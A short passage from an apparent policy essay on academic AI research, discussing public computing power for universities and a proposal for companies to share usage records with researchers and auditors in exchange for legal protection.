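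Public computing power would make universities less dependent on companies for expensive experiments, but it might not make their research more varied. Some of the field's most prestigious universities were among the narrowest in Klinger and colleagues' study. A university with a large computer might use it to compete with Google on the same problems. Funders could reduce this risk by reserving some computing time for subjects that companies neglect, such as medical uses of AI.

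For research on AI in use, access to data is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved academics limited samples of their usage records, with private details protected, and let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements. In return, companies would get some legal protection, because the records could help people sue them. The proposal is modeled on banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from being sued for doing so in good faith. The tools for recording and sharing AI usage already exist, but a company that expects its records to reveal harm has little reason to share them voluntarily.
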